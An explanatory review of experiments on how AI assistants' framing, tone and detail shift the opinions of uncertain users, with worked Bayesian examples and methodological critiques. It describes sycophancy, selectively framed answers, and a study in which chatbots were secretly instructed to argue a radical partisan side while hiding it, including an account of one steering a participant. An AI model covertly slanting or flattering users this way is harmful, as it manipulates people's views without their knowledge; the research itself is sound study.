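# How AI assistants' framing shifts the opinions of users who start out uncertain

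## What uncertainty, framing and opinion change mean, and how they are measured

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to write fitting replies. Besides practical questions, people ask assistants about matters on which opinions differ, often because they have not made up their minds. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran several experiments on how the answers affect people's opinions. The results are easy to misread, partly because "unsure" can mean different things, and partly because the opinions people report on a questionnaire can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

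Suppose someone's city is about to vote on making its buses free. They lean slightly in favour, at 55 on a scale from 0 (wholly against) to 100 (wholly for), and after asking an assistant about it they put themselves at 70. They may have moved because the answer contained facts they did not know, such as that more people rode the bus in towns that tried the policy. The answer may instead have selected true facts that favoured the policy and left out the towns where service got worse for lack of fare money. Or perhaps it sounded very sure, or told them their instinct was a good one, and they liked hearing that.

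Experiments can separate these causes. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, did so for conversations in which an AI argues against a conspiracy theory that the participant believes. They varied one condition at a time. In one version they instructed the AI to inform rather than persuade, in another they told participants beforehand that it would try to change their minds, and in another they barred it from using evidence and reasoning. Only barring evidence and reasoning weakened the effect much. However, those participants already held a view, and the facts on those subjects mostly support one side, so the result may not apply to someone undecided about bus fares.

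Framing is the choice of facts, emphasis, wording and tone with which an answer presents a question. It includes the hand-picked towns and the sure tone, and it doesn't require false statements. A model's default lean is the side its answers favor when nobody has told it to take one. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to fit its answers to the user's views or wish for approval. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as disproportionate agreement with users, whether or not they have the facts right.

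A default lean and sycophancy can look identical in a single user, but comparing users who start on opposite sides of an issue can distinguish them. Suppose one user rates their support for free buses at 40 out of 100 and another at 60. A default lean in favour pushes both ratings up, and they converge if the doubter moves further. Sycophancy pushes the doubter down and the supporter up, so their ratings diverge. A study that records how far people moved, but not in which direction, will miss this difference.

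### Two people who both say 50%

A person's starting position, before they hear from the assistant, consists of their stance and their belief strength. Stance is the side they take, and belief strength is the distance of their rating from the midpoint of the scale. The voter at 55 therefore has a stance in favour and a belief strength of 5. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) subtract 50 from each rating, then use the sign of the result as the stance and its size as the belief strength. They also treat belief strength as a measure of confidence. This requires only one question, but belief strength can differ from certainty, which is how sure a person is of their own rating and can be high even at the midpoint.

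One factual part of the bus question is the share of towns where free buses cut car traffic. A newcomer has no idea what that share is, while a transport researcher who has followed the matter for years thinks it is about half. Both say 50% when asked for the chance that the next town will see less traffic.

The Beta distribution can represent the difference between the newcomer's belief and the researcher's. It spreads a person's belief over every possible share from 0 to 100%, and two numbers, a and b, set its shape. Roughly, a and b are the numbers of favourable and unfavourable cases that the belief is equivalent to having seen, and the best single guess is a/(a + b). The newcomer's belief is Beta(1,1), which is flat, meaning that every share is equally plausible. The researcher's is Beta(20,20), a hump around one half, with about 95% of its weight between 35% and 65%. Each new favourable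 case adds 1 to a, and each unfavourable one adds 1 to b.

Now both read about four more towns, and traffic fell in all four.

- Newcomer: Beta(5,1), so the best guess is 5/6, or 83%.
- Researcher: Beta(24,20), so the best guess is 24/44, or 55%.

They gave the same answer at the start, saw the same evidence and made no mistake, yet the newcomer moved 33 points and the researcher 5. A survey with a single question would have filed them as the same kind of undecided person. (The slider that Wu and colleagues used could not rest on 50 at all, so each would first have had to pick a side.)

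The calculation assumes that the four towns are a fair sample. If an assistant mentioned them because they turned out well, the newcomer's 83% is poorly supported. The researcher makes the same error, but it has little effect because the researcher's prior belief carries as much weight as forty cases, against only four new ones. This seems the most direct reason to worry about slanted answers to uncertain people in particular, because the less someone knows, the more the selection of facts determines the opinion they form.

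### Strong and weak attitudes

Psychologists studied these questions for decades before chatbots. They call a person's overall evaluation of something an attitude. A strong attitude lasts, resists attack and affects what the person thinks and does. *Attitude Strength* (Petty, Siev and Briñol, 2023) reviews the field. Researchers have proposed many things that make an attitude strong, including certainty, importance, knowledge, how quickly the attitude comes to mind, and extremity, which is close to what belief strength means here. Several have tried to reduce the list to a few underlying factors, without agreement, and the review still recommends treating the items as distinct.

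Certainty differs from the others because it is a judgement about one's own judgement. Rucker, Tormala and colleagues (2014), in *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*, define it as the sense that one's attitude is correct, and note that people can hold equally extreme attitudes with different degrees of certainty. Certainty can also change while the attitude stays the same. In one experiment they describe, participants argued against the same message, but some believed it made a strong case and others a weak one. Nobody was persuaded, but those who thought they had resisted a strong case ended up more certain. In another, students gave their opinion of a university policy and then learned that most or few of their fellow students agreed. Those in the majority felt more certain.

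Both situations have a counterpart in a chat with an assistant. The voter at 55 might become more convinced of the same position after arguing with the assistant, or after hearing it agree. A study that measures only position would record no change in either case.

Weak attitudes usually change more easily than strong ones, but Petty and colleagues report exceptions. In one study, people read a message opposing their view on gun control. Those whose view rested on moral conviction were the least open to the message when it argued only one side, but the most open when it also granted a good point on their side. Assistants often write in this even-handed way, so they may also sway people with firm views.

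Certainty does not always protect an attitude either. Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008), in *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, propose that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already has. When people were made more certain of a one-sided attitude, it became harder to change, but greater certainty about a mixed attitude, with strong feelings both ways, made them easier to persuade. This is compatible with the example of the transport researcher, who was certain at the midpoint and nearly immovable, because the researcher is sure of a fact about towns, whereas Clarkson and colleagues' participants were sure of being torn. A survey could easily record both as "50, very certain".

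### How far a perfect reasoner would move

The Beta example held position fixed and varied certainty, but position also affects how far a belief moves, even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose the claim is "free buses will cut traffic in this city", and a piece of evidence is three times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by three. Someone who starts at 55% has odds of 55 to 45, or 1.22 to 1, which become 3.67 to 1, or 79%. Someone who starts at 95% has odds of 19 to 1, which become 57 to 1, or 98%. Equally strong evidence against the claim divides the odds by three, which lowers the first person's belief to 29% and the second's to 86%.

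So supporting evidence moves the person at 55% up by 24 points and the person at 95% up by 3. Contrary evidence moves the first down by 26 points, to 29%, and the second down by 9, to 86%, so only the first crosses the midpoint. Neither person has been gullible or stubborn. When an experiment finds that uncertain people move more, that result alone does not show a weakness in them.

It would be wrong to conclude that people with extreme views should always move less. For estimates of a quantity, the political scientists Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, set out a standard model:

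new estimate = old estimate + (evidence − old estimate) × weight

The weight is the variance of the old belief (how widely it spreads) divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the evidence. It is near 1 for someone very unsure who meets solid evidence, and near 0 for someone very sure who hears a rumour. A person's starting position matters only through the gap in the brackets, between the evidence and the old belief. If the evidence points to 40 and two people are equally unsure, each with a weight of one half, the one at 50 moves 5 points and the more extreme one, at 90, moves 25. How far people ought to move depends on the kind of question and on how sure they are, so it cannot be determined from a rating alone.

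Gerber and Green derive a test for biased learning from this. In their model, biased learners discount unwelcome evidence before they update their beliefs. The test requires comparing people who were equally uncertain beforehand and trusted the source equally. If these people are unbiased, they will give the evidence the same weight, so each will move the same fraction of the way from their old estimate to the evidence (half, for the two people above), even if they move a different number of points. Comparing unsure users with sure ones would not test for bias this way, because they differ in prior uncertainty. The model also does not cover every part of an opinion. Whether buses *should* be free depends partly on what a person cares about, and Gerber and Green keep such preferences separate from beliefs about facts.

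People come fairly close to following Bayes' rule, at least on political facts. Hill, in *Learning Together Slowly*, found that participants updated about 73% as much as the rule requires, with a modest bias towards what they already believed. But Bullock (2007), in *Bayesian Updating of Political Beliefs*, shows that some version of Bayesian updating can accommodate even polarisation and lasting disagreement, and argues that such a flexible rule is a poor standard of rationality. The calculations above show only that a pattern of movement could come from good reasoning. To call a shift a fault, we would also need to show, for instance, that nothing in the answer gave a reason for it, or that the assistant repeated the user's own guess as though it were new evidence.

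### What a change in ratings can hide

In most experiments, participants give a rating, see an AI answer, and then rate again. Belief shift is the number of points by which the rating moves towards the assistant's stance, and it is negative if the rating moves away. A belief switch is a change of stance, which occurs when the rating crosses the midpoint. The two measures can rank the same people differently. Suppose an assistant argues against free buses, and voters rate their support from 0 to 100. A voter who goes from 55 to 45 has a shift of 10 and a switch, while one who goes from 95 to 60 has a shift of 35 and no switch.

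A 100-point scale leaves little room for measured change near its ends. A person at 95 can rise by at most 5 points, while a person at 55 can rise by 45, so an assistant that argues in favour will seem to have more effect on the moderate person even if it persuades both equally. Measuring change in odds solves this for probabilities, since moving from 55% to 79% or from 95% to 98% roughly triples the odds. It helps less with agreement ratings, because a 95 on "buses should be free" is not a probability.

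Regression to the mean is a subtler problem. People's answers vary from one occasion to the next, and someone who gives an unusually high rating today will probably give one closer to the average tomorrow. Yu and Chen (2015) showed in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* that this can be mistaken for influence. Thirteen students rated 280 faces for attractiveness. After each rating, they were told that other students' average rating was on the screen, hidden inside a black box. Half an hour later they rated the faces again, and by the usual analysis their ratings had moved towards the group's. The computer had tended to set the group's ratings below high first ratings and above low ones, and second ratings tend to move in those directions anyway. When Yu and Chen controlled for the first rating, the effect disappeared. The sample was tiny, but it was enough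 to show that the method could produce an apparent conformity effect even when participants had not seen the group's ratings.

The same thing can happen with an assistant that always argues against the user's first stance. If the average opinion is near the midpoint, ratings move back towards the middle by chance, and this adds to the measured persuasion. If the assistant always agrees with the user, the same movement hides part of any real effect. Costello and colleagues kept only participants who rated their conspiracy theory at 50 or above, so some fall in ratings was expected even without any argument. To account for this, they had 203 people talk with the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

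A first answer near the midpoint may not mean anything. *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) reports that people who answer "50%" often mean "I don't know". Earlier comparisons suggest that such people, given a slider, will put it more or less anywhere. In the paper's survey of 5,366 Dutch adults on health risks, fewer people answered exactly 50% when they used a slider than when they typed a number. But the slider answers matched people's reported health and habits at least as well as the typed ones, so they were not just noise.

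Even moderate noise in people's answers can look like opinion change. Suppose a person's settled view is 55 and their answers vary around it normally, with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 31% of their answers will fall below 50, and two answers in a row will land on opposite sides of 50 about 43% of the time, with no assistant involved. For someone settled at 80 with the same variation, two answers in a row will land on opposite sides only about once in 370 tries. A raw count of belief switches will therefore make weakly held views look very easy to overturn.

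A control group solves most of this. Its participants answer the same questions without the AI treatment, so researchers can subtract the change that would have happened anyway. Jiang and colleagues had people discuss a controversial topic with a chatbot that opposed them, and asked about agreement and confidence separately. On a five-point scale, agreement changed by an average of 0.869 points after a standard chatbot and 0.927 after one that knew personal details about the user. It changed by 0.747 in the control group, which was not a statistically significant difference from either chatbot group. They counted changes in either direction as positive, so random variation added to the averages instead of cancelling out. Their control group had also read a written statement against its view, and could search the web. The comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to a written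 argument. To measure the effect of the argument itself, they would have needed another group that read nothing on the topic.

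## A test of tone and detail on weak and strong beliefs

Wu and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs respond to the detail and tone of an AI answer as well as to the side it takes, and whether people who start with weak beliefs respond more. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysed answers from 304 of the 320 US adults they recruited online. Each participant judged 24 claims. Some were factual claims based on people's web searches, and others were opinions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post contested views and invite others to argue. Participants rated each claim from 0 to 100, read an AI answer and said which side they thought it took. Then they rated the claim again, with their first rating still marked on the slider. The AI was always right about the facts, but participants did not know this. On opinions, it agreed with the participant half the time.

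Every answer came in six versions, which combined two levels of detail with three tones. The less detailed answers had one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, and the more detailed ones had at least two of each. The neutral tone was the model's ordinary style. For the other two tones, Wu and colleagues had the model add either hedges, such as "I'm not sure", or definitive phrases, such as "Undoubtedly", without changing the content. They call the hedged, neutral and definitive tones low, medium and high confidence.

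Participants read a finished answer and could not ask follow-up questions, so the experiment did not test a conversation. They may also have been easy to persuade, since 94% reported at least moderate trust in AI. Wu and colleagues excluded 16 people, six for failing an attention check and ten for getting fewer than half of the factual claims right. If the accuracy rule counted final answers, it would have removed people who ignored an AI that was always correct, but ten people can't have affected the results much.

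### Five kinds of change

Wu and colleagues' formulas use each rating minus 50. Call the first result x₁ and the second x₂, and let a be 1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. Then:

belief switch = 1 if x₁ × x₂ is negative, and 0 otherwise

belief shift = a × (x₂ − x₁)

The product in the first formula is negative only when the two ratings lie on opposite sides of the midpoint. Multiplying by a in the second formula makes every movement towards the AI's side positive, whichever side that is.

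Suppose an assistant argues against free buses, so a is −1. One voter's support falls from 55 to 40, which gives x₁ = 5 and x₂ = −10. The product is −50, so this is a switch, and the shift is −1 × (−10 − 5) = 15. Another voter's support falls from 90 to 75, which gives x₁ = 40 and x₂ = 25. The shift is again 15, but the product is positive, so there is no switch. The assistant moved both voters equally far, but a study that counted only changes of side would record an effect only on the first voter.

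Wu and colleagues also sorted the trials into five categories twice, first by the side the AI took and then by the side the participant thought it took.

| Category | What happens | Share, by the AI's actual side | Share, by the side the participant perceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | The AI disagrees and the person crosses to its side | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| Reinforcement | The AI agrees and the person's belief grows stronger | 28.7% | 32.6% |
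| Weakening | The AI disagrees and the person holds the same view less strongly | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Unchanged | The rating stays where it was | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Deviation | The rating moves away from the AI's side | 19.3% | 12.2% |

The voter who went from 55 to 40 counts as a flip, and the one who went from 90 to 75 counts as a weakening. Deviation includes both people who abandoned a view the AI had just supported and people who moved only from 70 to 68.

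The study had no group that rated the claims twice without reading an AI answer, so some of these changes could be chance. The published figures allow a rough check. The share of trials in which participants sided with the AI rose by 15 to 17 points, from 63.3% to 80.0% for facts and from 50.0% to 65.2% for opinions. But 21.0% of trials were flips, so in about 5% of trials the participant must have started on the AI's side and left it. If the two tasks had equal numbers of trials, people changed sides about 48% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and about 9% of the time when it agreed. Agreement from the AI probably kept some people from changing sides, so 9% may underestimate how often people would change by chance alone. Even so, chance seems unlikely to explain most of the flips.

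The missing control group matters less for comparing tones or levels of detail. Participants saw versions chosen at random, so chance should affect the results for each version about equally. But researchers can't assign belief strength at random, so comparing weak and strong beliefs needs more care.

### More detail, and a plain tone

More detailed answers changed people's opinions more. In the statistical model, detail had a coefficient of 0.87 for belief switch, so it multiplied the odds of changing sides by about 2.4. It also added 3.7 points to the belief shift. (The paper gives the same average shift, 11.6, for both levels of detail, which must be a misprint.) Both coefficients describe the effect of detail in hedged answers, because the model allows the effect to vary with tone, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that it did.

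It is debatable whether this is an effect of framing. A second fact or citation can be a further reason to believe something, and it is reasonable to be moved more by two good reasons than by one. On factual claims, every answer was correct, and as participants' agreement rose, the share of claims they got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.0%.

Much larger experiments also found that information persuades. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults took part in experiments that compared people whom a model tried to persuade on political issues with a control group that had no such conversation. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, it moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the persuasion strategies they tried,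 each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The strategies also differed in other ways, which could affect that correlation, but the information prompt's advantage comes from random assignment.

The extra information was often less accurate, though. With the prompt that asked for facts, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, against 78% with other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the false claims were what persuaded people. When they told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Persuasiveness seems to depend on how many relevant claims an answer contains, and someone who knows little about a subject can't easily tell which are true.

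Length could also play a part, since an answer with more facts usually has more words. Smyth (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, later made an AI write about as briefly and slowly as a skilled human debater, which cut its messages from roughly 300 words to 50. It became 4.2 points less persuasive and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. But shorter messages also hold fewer reasons, so this result does not show whether the number of words or the number of reasons mattered. To separate the two, researchers would need to pad an answer with words that add no information and see whether people's opinions still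 shifted more.

Neutral answers moved ratings the most on average, although Wu and colleagues had expected people to move more the more confident an answer sounded. Ratings moved by an average of 10.6 points towards hedged answers, 15.6 towards neutral ones and 13.2 towards definitive ones. Compared with hedging, the neutral tone roughly doubled the odds of a switch (coefficient 0.76), but the definitive tone did not change them significantly. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence puts people off.

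These results don't establish that, though it may be true. Both coefficients compare a tone with hedging, so finding that only one is significant doesn't show that neutral and definitive answers differ from each other. A more cautious reading is that hedging made answers less persuasive, while words like "undoubtedly" made them no more persuasive than the model's plain style. Participants' own impressions fit this reading. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI's influence on them at an average of 63 for neutral answers, 62 for definitive ones and 57 for hedged ones.

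Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, also found that a definitive tone did not win more agreement. They showed each of 800 people a picture and a short scenario, along with a model's moral verdict and its reasoning, which usually contained a planted error. Compared with a neutral tone, words such as "definitely" and "clear" barely changed people's agreement with the verdict, but lowered their odds of reporting an error by roughly 40%. So a confident tone can make people less careful without changing their opinion, an effect that Wu and colleagues' sliders would not have shown. Unlike in Wu and colleagues' study, hedging made no clear difference to agreement either. But each person saw only one verdict and gave no opinion beforehand, so small effects would have been harder to detect.

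In Wu and colleagues' factual trials, the AI was always right, so its hedges only held people back from the correct answer. Hedges can help when they mark actual mistakes. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI partner that sometimes made wrong moves. When the researchers added hedges to exactly those moves, people accepted 34% of them instead of 59%. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, people accepted slightly more of the mistakes it failed to hedge, 62% instead of 56%. Perhaps people who see an assistant hedge now and then assume its other statements are safe.

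A warning about uncertainty can also change how sure people are without changing what they answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing a model's uncertainty. Marking it on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more but did not change their confidence in their final answers. Giving one uncertainty rating for the whole answer lowered that confidence. Wu and colleagues measured both position and certainty with a single slider, so they could not have separated these two effects.

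### Did weak beliefs really move more?

People with stronger initial beliefs switched sides less often and moved less towards the AI. The coefficients for initial belief strength were −0.89 for switch and −3.11 for shift. The shift coefficient can't be per point on the slider, because a belief 40 points stronger would then reduce the shift by 124 points, more than the whole scale. The unit is presumably one standard deviation, in which case someone whose initial belief was one standard deviation stronger moved about 3 points less and had about 0.4 times the odds of switching. Participants seem to have been somewhat aware of this, since those with weaker beliefs also reported being influenced more.

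Wu and colleagues split the trials into weak beliefs, within 25 points of the midpoint of 50, and strong ones. Weak beliefs moved more, and the differences between versions of the answer were also larger among them, particularly the advantage of the neutral tone. For undecided users this is the study's most important result, because it suggests that wording matters most to people with the least settled views. However, it rests on a comparison of averages. The statistical model does not let the effect of tone or detail depend on belief strength, so it does not test this difference, and Wu and colleagues did not choose their sample size to detect it. Their weak group is also broad enough to include people with clear opinions, such as someone who rates free buses at 74.

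The result for switching is hard to interpret because people with weaker beliefs start closer to the midpoint and need to move less to cross it. Suppose an opposing answer moves everyone by between 0 and 40 points, with every amount equally likely regardless of where they start. Someone at 55 would switch 87.5% of the time, someone at 75 would switch 37.5% of the time, and someone at 95 would never switch. The strength coefficient would be strongly negative, even though these people are equally easy to move.

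Belief shift avoids that problem but is limited by the end of the scale. Suppose every answer moves people 12 points towards the AI's position, or as far as the scale allows. The person at 95 moves 5 points when the AI agrees and 12 when it disagrees. If each happens half the time, that person moves 8.5 points on average, while someone at 60 moves the full 12. The 3.5-point gap comes entirely from the limit of the scale. Wu and colleagues' model accounts for whether participants thought the AI agreed with them, but assumes that belief strength has the same effect either way. Their −3.11 could therefore reflect strong believers resisting opposition, having no room to agree more, or both.

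How far participants shifted depended far more on whether the AI seemed to agree with them than on any aspect of its style. Those who thought it agreed shifted about 25 points less than those who thought it disagreed. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who initially disagreed with the AI's stance moved 15.2 points in the average condition, compared with 9.4 for all participants. The AI's advantage over human persuaders showed a similar pattern in the 2026 experiments, and Hackenburg and colleagues noted that people who already agreed had less room to change. Researchers therefore have to look separately at people whom the AI contradicts to learn whether weak beliefs are easier to move.

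Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, did this with a much simpler task. They showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then said either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", without giving reasons, and participants could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its recommendations.)

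People with extreme beliefs moved the most when the AI contradicted them. Those who put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less and were then told "over 21" rose 29 points on average, from 2.5% to 31.8%. Those at 90% or more who were told "under 21" fell by 20 points. People whose estimates were just across 50% from the AI's answer moved by only about 8 points. When the AI agreed with an extreme belief, people hardly moved.

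Bayes' rule suggests nearly the opposite pattern. The AI's answer was "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under, so that answer should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 2.75, provided the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's. A participant who put the chance at 2.5% should then move to 6.6%, and one who put it at 45% should move to 69%. By this standard, participants with extreme initial estimates moved much too far, and undecided ones didn't move far enough.

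A simple rule from Kovach and colleagues fits the averages better. People act as if "more likely over 21" means a probability of at least 68%. Those already above 68% don't change their estimate, and those below it move 41% of the way there. Someone at 2.5% goes to about 29%, and someone at 45% goes to about 54%. As in Gerber and Green's model, the change in belief is a gap multiplied by a weight, so extreme beliefs move further because their gap is larger.

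Certainty instead affected how much weight participants gave the AI. After all 160 faces, they rated once how confident they had been in their initial answers. Someone 50 points more confident on the 100-point scale gave the AI about 14 percentage points less weight, against an average weight of 34%. So when the AI disagreed, being confident reduced movement, while giving an extreme answer increased it. Because the rating came at the end, people who had mostly ignored the AI may have concluded from this that they were confident. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt Wu and colleagues' use of distance from the midpoint as a stand-in for certainty.

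How similar the two experiments look also depends on whether we measure the size of the shift or count how many people switch sides. In the faces task, the extreme group shifted by 29 points, but its average belief stayed on the "under 21" side. Someone at 45% who moves up 8 points crosses to the other side. So counting switches may well make weak beliefs look easier to overturn in both studies, even though they shifted less in one.

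The materials probably explain part of the disagreement about shifts. People typically took about four seconds to make their first guess about a face, and most people wouldn't defend even a 97% guess about a stranger's age. An extreme rating of a political opinion is more likely to rest on knowledge or commitment, which would make a person give less weight to a contrary answer. If so, Wu and colleagues' strong believers moved less because they were surer, and their extreme ratings were only a sign of this. The researchers didn't ask about certainty separately, so their data can't settle the question.

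The slider could not be set to 50, so someone with no view on free buses had to choose 49 or 51, and could then switch sides by moving it two points. The people with the weakest beliefs in this experiment therefore include some who had no belief and first picked a side almost at random.

Weak believers were more likely to follow the AI, but they were also more likely to move away from it and to misread which side it had taken. Participants misread the AI in 9.8% of trials. In those trials, 75% of ratings moved away from the AI's actual side, compared with 13% when people had read it correctly. Many of the people who misread it were presumably trying to follow it. Misreading does not fully explain the result, because weak believers still moved away more often in a statistical model that controlled for it. Some of the remaining difference could be ordinary fluctuation in how people rate weakly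 held beliefs.

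## Slanted accounts of unfamiliar subjects

Wu and colleagues' data can't separate people with a weak opinion from people with none. Other researchers have tried to study people with no opinion by choosing subjects that few Americans know about. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues gave people short histories of two little-known protests. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had people ask a chatbot about obscure policies, without telling them that it might take a side.

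### Four versions of the same history

Shu and colleagues recruited 1,912 people to match the US population on several characteristics. Each person read about the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for five days, and a 1968 campaign by student groups known as the Third World Liberation Front for university courses on the histories and cultures of ethnic minorities. After each text, participants answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal, meaning left-leaning) and averaged them across the two events.

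Each person read one of four versions, assigned at random. One was the Wikipedia article, and OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher and gave it no political viewpoint, so any slant came from its default lean. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave the model questions from the General Social Survey, along with the answers a liberal or a conservative would give, and then asked it for a summary (described in a companion paper, *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025).

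All the AI versions were factually accurate, so they differed in framing. Two invented sentences about the strike show how that can work:

- "For five days in 1919, 65,000 Seattle workers stood together in the country's first general strike."
- "For five days in 1919, 65,000 people in Seattle refused to work, and the strike failed."

Both accounts are true, but the first leaves out that the strikers lost, and the second leaves out that nobody in the country had done this before. A reader who knows nothing else about the strike can't notice either omission.

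| Version | Average opinion (1 to 5) | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| Default AI | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Liberal AI | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Conservative AI | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant but small. A tenth of a point is 2.5% of the scale's range, and would result if one reader in ten moved one step to the left and the rest did not move. A randomly chosen reader of the default version would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of the Wikipedia version about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

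Shu and colleagues describe the change from 3.47 to 3.57 as a shift from a moderate stance to leaning somewhat liberal. This overstates the change, because the description depends on the averages falling on either side of 3.5. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound if someone often asks chatbots for facts. That is possible, but each participant read two texts and answered straight away, so the experiment can't show whether the effect grows or even lasts until the next day.

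### Slant, or better writing?

The default version's effect was measured against Wikipedia, which may have a slant of its own. Karell and colleagues say they don't consider any source unbiased. The default version may also have shifted opinions partly because readers took in more of it. In a test of what readers remembered, apparently given to the same 1,912 people, those who read the default version answered more factual questions correctly than those who read Wikipedia. The difference was 0.48 standard deviations, over three times the effect on opinion. The AI texts had shorter sentences and scored better on standard measures of readability. Someone who takes in more of a story about striking workers may sympathise with them more, even if the story has no extra slant.

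Better recall can't explain the whole pattern, because readers of the conservative version also remembered more than Wikipedia readers, but their opinions moved the other way. It could still have contributed to the default result. Having the model rewrite the Wikipedia article in its own plain style, without changing the emphasis, would have helped separate the effect of recall from the effect of emphasis.

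Shu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's default summaries of similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots, tended to have a liberal framing. Other AI-written reference works may lean differently. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compares Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the encyclopedia Elon Musk's company xAI generates with its own model. Grokipedia's biographies place liberal politicians further left and conservative ones further right than Wikipedia's do, perhaps because the model writes about each politician as their supporters would. However, the software that scored the biographies doesn't distinguish between taking a politician's side and describing the politician's positions, so some of the difference may come from fuller description.

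### Who moved

The liberal version shifted readers to the left by nearly the same amount whatever their politics (0.21 points among liberals, 0.18 among moderates and 0.19 among conservatives). The conservative version had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives, who moved 0.17 points to the right, so it probably widened the gap between liberals and conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that a conservative prompt may work against the model's own lean and produce a less convincing text. Liberal readers may also have resisted the text. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

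The default version had no significant effect within any of the three groups, and Shu and colleagues' further analysis found moderate support for there being no effect in each. This is hard to reconcile with the overall result, because a text that has no effect in any group can't have one in the sample as a whole. I suspect the mismatch arose because the groups were small. If they were about equal in size, each comparison involved roughly 160 readers of each version, and a true effect of 0.1 points would reach significance only about one time in four. The default effect may be real but too small to detect in a third of the sample, or the overall result, which was itself not far from the significance threshold, may be partly due to chance.

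Shu and colleagues asked for opinions only after people had read the texts. Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average, but without each reader's starting position, individual belief shifts and belief switches can't be counted. Political ideology is also a poor substitute for a starting position, because a conservative who belongs to a union may have approved of strikes before reading anything.

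Another difficulty is that the questions were about strikes in general. Few readers would have known much about the Seattle strike, but they may already have had firm views on strikes.

### Chatbots with a hidden side

Fisher and colleagues asked people for their opinions beforehand. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. For the slanted versions, they put a hidden instruction in front of every message to respond as "a radical left US Democrat" or "a radical right US Republican", and to avoid words that would give this away.

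Each participant discussed two policies, one that conservatives usually support and one that liberals usually support. The conservative policy was either covenant marriage, which requires counselling before the wedding and makes divorce harder, or unilateralism, in which a country acts abroad without considering other states. The liberal policy was either the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against trafficking in wildlife and plants, or multifamily zoning, which sets land aside for buildings with several homes. Participants rated their agreement with each policy before and after exchanging at least three messages with the chatbot. About 81% began by asking what the policy was.

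One Republican's chat about zoning shows how this works. After hearing a definition, the participant decided to support multifamily zoning because it would help people who can't afford to buy. The conservative chatbot agreed that it could provide more homes for renters, then raised overcrowding, traffic and falling property values. The participant replied that expensive buildings might not be much of a problem. The chatbot agreed that location mattered, then returned to traffic, strain on infrastructure and the character of neighbourhoods. By the end the participant had moved from "agree" to "strongly disagree", and thanked the chatbot for raising things they hadn't thought of. People do make these objections, and none is absurd, but every reply after the participant expressed support ended on the case against, and someone new to the subject had little to answer it with.

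In the table, a figure of 2 means that people who used the slanted chatbot had twice the odds of a more conservative change in opinion, compared with members of the same party who used the neutral one. Figures below 1 mean a more liberal change.

| Participants and policies | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative policies | 0.43 | 2.7 |
| Republicans, conservative policies | 0.45 | 1.2 (not significant) |
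| Democrats, liberal policies | 1.0 (not significant) | 4.2 |
| Republicans, liberal policies | 1.2 (not significant) | 4.1 |

In three of the four cases where a chatbot's slant conflicted with a party's usual position on a policy, the chatbot moved that party's supporters against the position. Where the chatbot pushed in the direction a policy's usual supporters would like, it often added nothing. Fisher and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect. Republicans already supported the conservative policies, and the neutral chatbot had moved both parties towards the liberal ones, which left the liberal chatbot little room to increase support.

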